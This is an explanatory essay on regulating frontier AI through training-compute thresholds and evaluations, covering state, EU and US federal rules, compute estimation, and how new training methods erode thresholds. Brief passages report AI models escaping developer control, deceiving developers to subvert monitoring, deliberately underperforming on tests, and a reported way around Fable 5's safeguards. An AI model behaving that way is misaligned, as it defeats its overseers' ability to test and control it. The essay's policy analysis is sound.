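# The case that measurable AI risk proxies are better than no regulation

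## What are measurable risk proxies, and which laws use them?

A risk proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of a risk that nobody can measure directly. Regulators of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and on the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Since 2023, the United States government, the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that start from a compute figure and then require developers to test their models or disclose whether and how they test them.

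Defenders of these rules argue that even rules built on poor measures are better than none, because they build competence in government, bring out information that companies would otherwise keep private, prepare the way for stricter law and make carelessness easier to prove. They rarely claim that the measures are accurate. Critics answer that passing a test can create unwarranted confidence. Much of this dispute depends on what the rules require, which is fairly modest.

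### Why a law needs something to count

California's SB 53 shows the difficulty of regulating risk directly. The statute, listed as *California SB 53 September 2025* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will contribute to such an incident, but a company about to start a training run has to know whether the statute covers the company, and so does the attorney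 general who may later sue.

The California legislature set criteria for a workable trigger. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Compute does well on all of these counts, as Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can calculate it cheaply and in advance, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. On Heim and Koessler's rough prices, chip rental for the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Compute is also hard to game, because cutting it generally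 produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model any less capable. Still, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

### How to estimate training compute

Training a language model means exposing it to a huge body of text and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually measure this work by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. People easily confuse this total with chip speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion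 operations per second. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26.

A developer can also estimate the total from the design, before any chip runs. For a standard language model the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six has a simple origin. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more. (Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active part enters the formula.)

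Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Training on the same amount of text, the developer would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters before the American state laws applied.

The formula covers pre-training, the one large run that produces the basic model. Developers then refine the model with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Legislators can choose whether to count the compute used in these later stages. All three state laws count it, and a recital of the EU AI Act includes it along with compute used to generate synthetic data. Heim and Koessler argued against this in 2024, on the grounds that research linking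 compute to performance rested on pre-training alone and that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent more compute. The largest increase they knew of was 14 per cent, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also noted that there was no standard method for measuring compute, but they did not think the details mattered much because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year.

### Evaluations, safety frameworks and audits

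An evaluation examines the model itself, unlike compute, which describes how the model was made. A capability evaluation might check whether a model can help a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behaviour. Heim and Koessler consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute but a worse trigger for regulation, because it is much harder to measure and a rule's first threshold should be one that developers can check early.

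A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The state laws call it a "frontier AI framework" and list ten topics it must cover. These include the capability thresholds the developer uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its review before release, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). The developer decides the content. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the state's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

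An audit is an independent check of a developer's conduct against a stated standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, requires one every year. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. An auditor may therefore find that a company kept its promises and followed the statute, but the audit provision does not require the auditor to certify that a model is safe. In California and New York, developers need only disclose how far outside evaluators took part. According to CSIS, legislators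 in both states considered requiring outside review but dropped the idea.

### The main instruments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act remains in force, according to a September survey of compute thresholds (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, a substantially rewritten version (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The codified version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that takes effect the same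 day as New York's (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcement | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government of training plans; report on the security of model weights; share red-team results | Federal government, through mandatory reports | Revoked, January 2025 | Heim and Koessler; Ansari |
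| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP: rebuttable presumption of systemic risk | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | European Commission, which can fine providers | In force | Heim and Koessler; Ansari |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 | AGORA; Davis Wright Tremaine |
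| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement to a state office | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | New York State Legislature; New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit and whistleblower protection | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Morrison Foerster |

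The European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, so a provider whose model crosses it may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. CSIS also notes that the European rules cover a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

The three state laws share most of their wording, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a frontier model. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report on release, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework, summarise the results of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks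 from using their models internally. The civil penalties apply only to this higher-revenue group, so other frontier developers face no fine under these laws for breaking the rules. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company in the higher-revenue group. The first version of RAISE allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

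The duty to report incidents covers only four kinds of event. The first two are theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, which count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

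The engrossed text of the Illinois law gives January 2028 as the date for the framework and the audit, but the National Law Review gives that date for transparency and incident reports as well.

### Filter and verdict

A legislator can put a proxy to two quite different uses. As a filter, the number decides whom somebody must examine. As a verdict, it decides what a developer may release. The cost of a mistake differs accordingly. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. A verdict that wrongly clears a dangerous model puts it on the market with official approval. (A filter can fail badly too, by leaving a dangerous model unexamined.)

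In their case for compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less definitive duties, and that regulators should reserve more burdensome, definitive requirements for measures that track risk more closely. They would use compute to select models, then use evaluations and risk assessments to determine what safeguards each one needs. Older regulation has similar first stages. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it undertakes a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services.

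All five instruments in the table use compute as a filter. Crossing the threshold brings duties to notify, test, report or publish, but does not bar release under any of them. The California legislature acknowledged in its SB 53 findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation, so it did not treat falling below the threshold as proof of safety.

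Like compute, test results do not establish under these laws that a model is safe. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their red-team results but set no passing score. The European Act goes furthest, because a provider must mitigate the systemic risks it finds as well as look for them, but running the evaluations does not satisfy that duty. Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments and their results, but no provision treats a good result as a finding of safety. The duties in each state statute also add to those under other law, so complying with the statute does not relieve a developer of its other legal duties.

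New York came closer to making a model's release depend on whether it is safe. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum noted at the time. The ban depended on a judgement about risk, not a test score, and the operative duties in the 2026 text do not include it. At the federal level, CSIS quotes the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett as saying in 2026 that the administration was studying a process for releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

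The state laws can make it illegal to release a model, but the developer sets the conditions. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that reaches a certain capability threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. This restriction doesn't apply to companies that never made the promise, and a company can drop the promise by changing its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

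## Better than what? The comparison the argument makes

The laws described so far use compute to decide whom to examine, and they leave most judgements about safety to developers. Nobody can defend them on the ground that they will catch every dangerous model. The defence compares them with what would happen if they did not exist, and it has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet measure directly how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.
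2. The available proxies pick out dangerous models better than chance would.
3. Duties tied to the proxies build government competence, bring out information, prepare stronger rules and make carelessness easier to prove, even when the proxy is wrong about a particular model.
4. The rules also create false assurance, which is confidence in a model's safety that exceeds what its test results support, but this costs less than the four goods are worth.

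If all four hold, the rules are better than no rules.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has supplied some of the best evidence for the first premise. In 2023 the company promised stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capability levels. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) had found those levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

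The second premise is modest, since a proxy can do better than chance and still be wrong most of the time. Heim and Koessler make the stronger claim that compute correlates with both capability and risk.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a model crosses the 10^26 threshold and turns out to be harmless. Officials who read the developer's risk assessment have still learned how to read one, and the public can still see what the developer promised to do. These benefits come from the developer's duty to report, so they remain even when the proxy is wrong about a model. They would be lost if the proxy were no better than random selection, because officials would then spend their time on companies with nothing dangerous to report.

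The fourth premise is incomplete because it leaves out the cost of compliance and the risk that officials abuse their new powers, the losses that critics of heavier regulation care about most. How much false assurance it would take to undermine the argument also depends on how often people drop a precaution because of a passed test.

### Better than nothing, sufficient, or best available

"Better than nothing" is a modest conclusion. It does not imply that the rules reduce catastrophic risk to a level people would accept, or that no better rule is available. A critic could therefore show that a dangerous model can comply fully with SB 53, or draft a better statute, without refuting the conclusion. A defender must also do more than prove that compute is the best trigger, because a rule that uses the best trigger could still be worse than no rule.

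The published defences are mostly about triggers. Heim and Koessler defend compute as the best available first filter but say it is not sufficient on its own.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, replies to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked whether the law should look at a model's actual risks regardless of its cost and compute. The essay argues that measuring actual risk in every new model would require thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that plainly pose no danger, and that start-ups could not afford them. Other triggers, such as the number of users, track capability less well, and regulators can often measure them only after release. The essay proposes testing every model above a compute threshold, restricting only those whose results show danger, and raising the threshold whenever a generation of models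 proves safe. It concedes that compute thresholds do nothing about problems like racial bias or non-consensual sexual imagery.

Samuel Hammond comes closer to the modest argument in a list of theses republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He argues that the United States has a national interest in monitoring the most capable models, and that someone can doubt the value of most AI regulation and still want oversight of the few companies that build those models. He sees compute thresholds as a temporary way to identify those companies. He also warns that rules based on "use" or "risk" sound friendlier to business but often cover far more of the economy, and he cites the EU AI Act as an example.

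Some critics who want lighter rules reject even the modest conclusion, at least for government review of models before release. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the current federal scheme "worse than no framework at all". The James Madison Institute objects that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which may start with safety and later extend to what models are allowed to say. Neither objection applies to compute thresholds as such. A duty to publish a safety framework gives officials much less leverage than a power to delay a release.

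Critics who want stronger rules usually argue that weak ones are not enough. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls on Congress to set requirements for frontier models and to consider a temporary power to restrict them, subject to court review. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory incident reports backed by powers of investigation, because voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient". People with these views can call a weak rule inadequate and still accept that it is better than none, but the AI Now Institute has claimed that weak regulation is as bad as none.

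### What companies promise when no law requires it

Without AI-specific rules, developers still face ordinary tort law, under which people they injure can sue. They also make voluntary commitments. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023.

This policy's capability levels proved very ambiguous, but by Anthropic's own account it achieved a good deal. The company built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic also credits such policies with informing the laws in California and New York.

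Anthropic dropped its strictest commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The older policy, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it, required the company to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, records that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports, although the analysts' first reaction to the update was "rather negative". Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

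Anthropic explains the change in the February text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. This is a good argument for a common rule but a weaker one for the state laws, which let each developer write its own framework and so leave much of the competitive pressure in place.

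SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the pledge. The company addresses that law in a separate compliance document and still describes the scaling policy as voluntary. Even if the pledge had been part of the statutory framework, Anthropic could have withdrawn it. On this point, the law adds only a requirement to give notice and a penalty for breaking a promise before withdrawing it.

A second set of promises came in September 2026, when six companies signed an AI safety accord with the White House that nobody can enforce in court. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met the signatories on December 3 and announced dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and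 to "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. This schedule is faster than that of the Illinois law, whose audit requirement starts in 2028. However, a signatory that misses a date faces no fine, and the announcement did not specify what the auditor would check models against or who would see the findings.

### Review at the government's discretion

Federal officials have also pressured developers directly. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government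 access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

The order therefore also uses a risk proxy, but the proxy is a classified test score instead of a published compute figure. The order also states that it does not create mandatory licensing. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy forum, points out that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute to support it.

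The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official told reporters that they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had access to it.

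Ten days after the order, the government imposed a restriction outside any voluntary scheme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on June 12 that required it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

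Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the order. It followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could get it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). A senior White House official, speaking anonymously, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

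Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. In return it agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The parties negotiated these terms in private.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, then released it generally about two weeks later. Analysts on both the left and the right concluded that the United States now had de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, and the Center for American Progress did so in August. The timing supports this conclusion but does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, since the company said only that the government had asked.

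### Is a crude public number better than private judgement?

There is a serious case for keeping the benchmark secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the arrangement but gives its rationale: a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer who knew the test questions could also train a model to do badly on them. Separately, a capability test may be a better filter than compute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the planned benchmark as "a sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's compute-based order.

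These points justify hiding the questions and the methods, but they do much less to justify hiding the trigger, the time limits or the grounds for a decision. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where for decades the government has published thresholds such as the key length of encryption software while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, and adversaries learned little. She suggests the same split for AI, with a public compute or capability screen followed by classified testing. Londoño, who wants lighter rules, would also publish the criteria and withhold details that could help an attacker.

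Secrecy also favours companies that already have access to officials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Some smaller companies did attend a review meeting on August 4, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Everyone can at least see a public number like 10^26.

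Private review builds some competence in government, because NSA officials will learn from the models they test. It does less for the other three goods in the argument. The government gets information that the public does not, and officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Congress cannot easily build on a framework it has not read, which is why a coalition asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). An injured person also cannot easily cite an unpublished standard in court.

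Private review can also give false assurance. De Mooy expects companies will be able to advertise that a model completed the government's 30-day review. Customers would then know that somebody had tested the model, but not what the test was or how the model did. Critics who count false assurance against published rules have to count it against private review as well.

Discretion does have one advantage, which is speed. A compute threshold cannot address a flaw found days after a launch, and the state laws impose fines after a violation. Anthropic itself says government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The Atlantic Council proposes keeping an emergency power but requiring a written finding, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence.

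Published thresholds are therefore preferable for deciding whom to examine, but they cannot replace a power to act quickly. A state law also doesn't remove federal discretion. The Commerce Department sent its letter more than five months after SB 53 took effect. A state rule has to be worth having in addition to private promises and federal pressure, because both continue after the rule takes effect.

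## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

A published threshold is useful only if it directs officials to the right models. The argument for imperfect rules requires compute to identify these models better than chance, and defenders of thresholds usually claim it does much better than that. They made their main case in 2024, when developers still spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training. Developers have since changed how they build models, and the case has only partly held up.

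### The case for compute in 2024

Heim and Koessler argued that six features make compute useful to regulators. It tracks risk, is easy to measure and is hard to circumvent. Developers know it before training, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with the cost of a model, which keeps small firms out of scope. Five of these features make compute convenient to use, and only the first concerns how dangerous a model is.

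Three correlations link training compute to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data, along regular curves called scaling laws. Lower loss usually goes with greater capability, and greater capability usually brings more risk, because people can misuse the model for worse things and will rely on it more heavily. Heim and Koessler concede that all three correlations are imperfect. Some capabilities seem to jump while loss falls smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society copes with attacks.

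Imperfect correlations weaken one another when they form a chain. If each of the three were 0.8, and compute affected risk only through these steps, then in a simple linear model the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. (The 0.8 is only an illustration.)

The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputed the claim about risk in the same year, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps shifting, so thresholds may quickly become obsolete. According to Ansari, she also faulted thresholds for ignoring the ways developers can improve a model's performance after training. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds and had described the existing rules inaccurately. They agreed that the link between compute and risk could weaken but expected this to happen gradually. The two sides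 therefore disagreed less about how accurately compute tracks risk than about whether a crude first filter is worth having.

Of training compute's practical features, the fact that it can be known early has held up best, since a company still has to budget for a large training run before starting it. Compute has become harder to measure, however. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list questions that a legislator would now have to settle. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the company count the repeated work twice? Does a failed experiment count? If a model keeps learning after release, is all the compute used to run it training compute? They accept that these questions have answers, but expect states to choose different ones, so a model might be covered in one state and not in another.

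Training compute is easiest to verify when one cloud company hosts the whole run. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball pointed out that developers were learning to spread training over several data centres, which makes the full scale harder for others to see. He did not worry much about the leading companies hiding runs this way. Spreading the work also doesn't change the total compute that counts under the law, so the problem is enforcement.

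The public knows less about a model's training compute than a cloud company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan could not say whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had crossed 10^26 operations, and the research group Epoch AI describes its compute estimates for some of these models as speculative. The same uncertainty applies to any closed model of 2026 whose developer does not disclose the figure. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how often a threshold has missed a dangerous model.

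Heim and Koessler's claim about circumvention applies only to a given model design and training method. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion. That distinction matters for deciding whether to blame the developer, but a capable model below the compute threshold isn't covered by the law either way.

### Capability from other sources

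When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Google has an interest in the question because the rules apply to it. The essay describes several newer methods that weaken the link between the compute a law counts and what a model can do.

The best-known example is reasoning training, in which a developer uses reinforcement learning and related techniques to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, with GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the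 compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and the same amount of additional pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

Heim and Koessler already knew that work after pre-training could raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, and they suggested that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten. But their advice to count only pre-training is now outdated. By mid-2025, industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reasoning training, for example, has a total of 1.1 × 10^26. It crosses the American threshold of 10^26 only because the state laws include the later stages.

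Counting all training compute does not completely solve the problem, because a simple sum gives an operation of reasoning training the same weight as an operation of pre-training. Epoch researchers also estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is generally stronger.

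Distillation creates a different gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student learns more per operation than it would from ordinary text, but laws typically count only the student's own training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta has used the method for the smaller models in its Llama 4 family. If the same company owns both models and the teacher exceeds the threshold, officials will at least know about the company and may learn something about the student from the teacher's assessment, but they lose that advantage when someone else trains the student.

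A related method is to train a model on text written by another model. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. A European recital counts such compute, but Biden's order did not. Developers also build reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that regulatory frameworks left out the compute used for these reward models.

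Developers and users can also improve a model's results without further training, by letting it reason for longer, running it many times and choosing the best answer, or giving it tools such as a web browser and a coding environment. Researchers call the computation used to run a model inference compute. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model can use more inference compute. Neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counted inference compute. Lowering a training threshold would not fix this, because the same model's capability also depends on how much computation its user runs it with.

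These methods weaken the link between compute and capability but don't break it. Reasoning training works best on a strong pre-trained model, and a student model needs a capable teacher model. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear where companies use the most compute. Compute therefore still indicates fairly well who is at the frontier, but it has become a poor guide to what a particular smaller model can do.

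### How quickly a fixed threshold decays

Even without new kinds of training, developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Ball explained why in an essay from spring 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Banking rules can use the size of a bank as a trigger because banks generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, and companies want to cut it whether or not a law gives them another reason. He cited a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. (Parameters are only one factor in training compute, so the saving in compute may have been quite different.)

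Suppose that efficiency triples every year. After *t* years, a developer can match a model that once took 10^26 operations with

10^26 / 3^t operations

At this rate, the training compute required falls to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. It drops below the European threshold as well within about 25 months. The rate is an assumption, and real progress differs between tasks, but a slower rate would only delay the result.

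Computation also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At their prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. If both trends held for 2.1 years, a developer could reach the same capability with about a tenth of the operations, each at half the price, for around $3.5 million.

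The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold leads to more of both kinds of mistake over time. It covers a growing number of models that are well behind the frontier, while models just below it become as capable as those that once worried legislators. Ball argued that if regulators keep raising the threshold, smaller developers will soon reach the old level of capability without oversight, but if regulators leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

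Ball also doubted that a threshold high enough to cover only the largest companies would achieve much, since those companies already took safety seriously. This seems less convincing after a series of disclosures in 2026 that described AI agents escaping their developers' control, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. His objection was strongest against expensive duties. He thought compute thresholds were fine, for the time being, for getting a few leading companies to talk to the government.

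A legislator can allow for some of the decay. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, began with a pure compute threshold, and its sponsors later added a condition that training must cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that sum bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy twice as many 2.1 years later, so the threshold would have risen without a new vote. But it would have followed the price of chips rather than the capability of models. A law could instead count "effective compute", which adjusts for efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years from now would count as 10^26. Heim and Koessler advise against using this measure in regulation, because researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it and officials would need confidential information to check it.

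The remaining option is to let somebody revise the threshold. The European Commission can amend its own by delegated act. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to review the American threshold every couple of months, which is hard to imagine under that procedure. They also warn against lowering a threshold automatically as efficiency improves, since society may learn to cope with a capability that once seemed dangerous. According to Epoch AI, revising the threshold can account for better pre-training but probably not for the newer methods, and researchers do not yet understand how each of those methods affects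 capability.

### What an imprecise filter can still do

To see how much error a rule can have and still be useful, suppose developers produce 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 968 | 970 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

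Officials examine 30 models, of which 8 are dangerous and 22 are harmless. They miss 2 other dangerous models but avoid 970 examinations. Of the selected models, 27 per cent are dangerous, compared with 1 per cent of all models. Thirty models chosen at random would include an average of 0.3 dangerous ones.

If the legislature banned every model above the line and cleared every model below it, the ban would remove 22 harmless models from the market, nearly three for each dangerous one, and the 2 dangerous models it missed would go on sale with official approval. If the same line only triggered an examination, the developers of the 22 harmless models would lose some time and money. The public would be no worse protected against the 2 missed models than with no law, unless people took the lack of an examination as a sign of safety.

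The premise that training compute picks out dangerous models better than chance is quite secure, because compute could become a much worse filter and still meet that standard. If small models improved until only 4 of the 30 selected models were dangerous, a model picked from those 30 would still be about thirteen times as likely to be dangerous as an average model.

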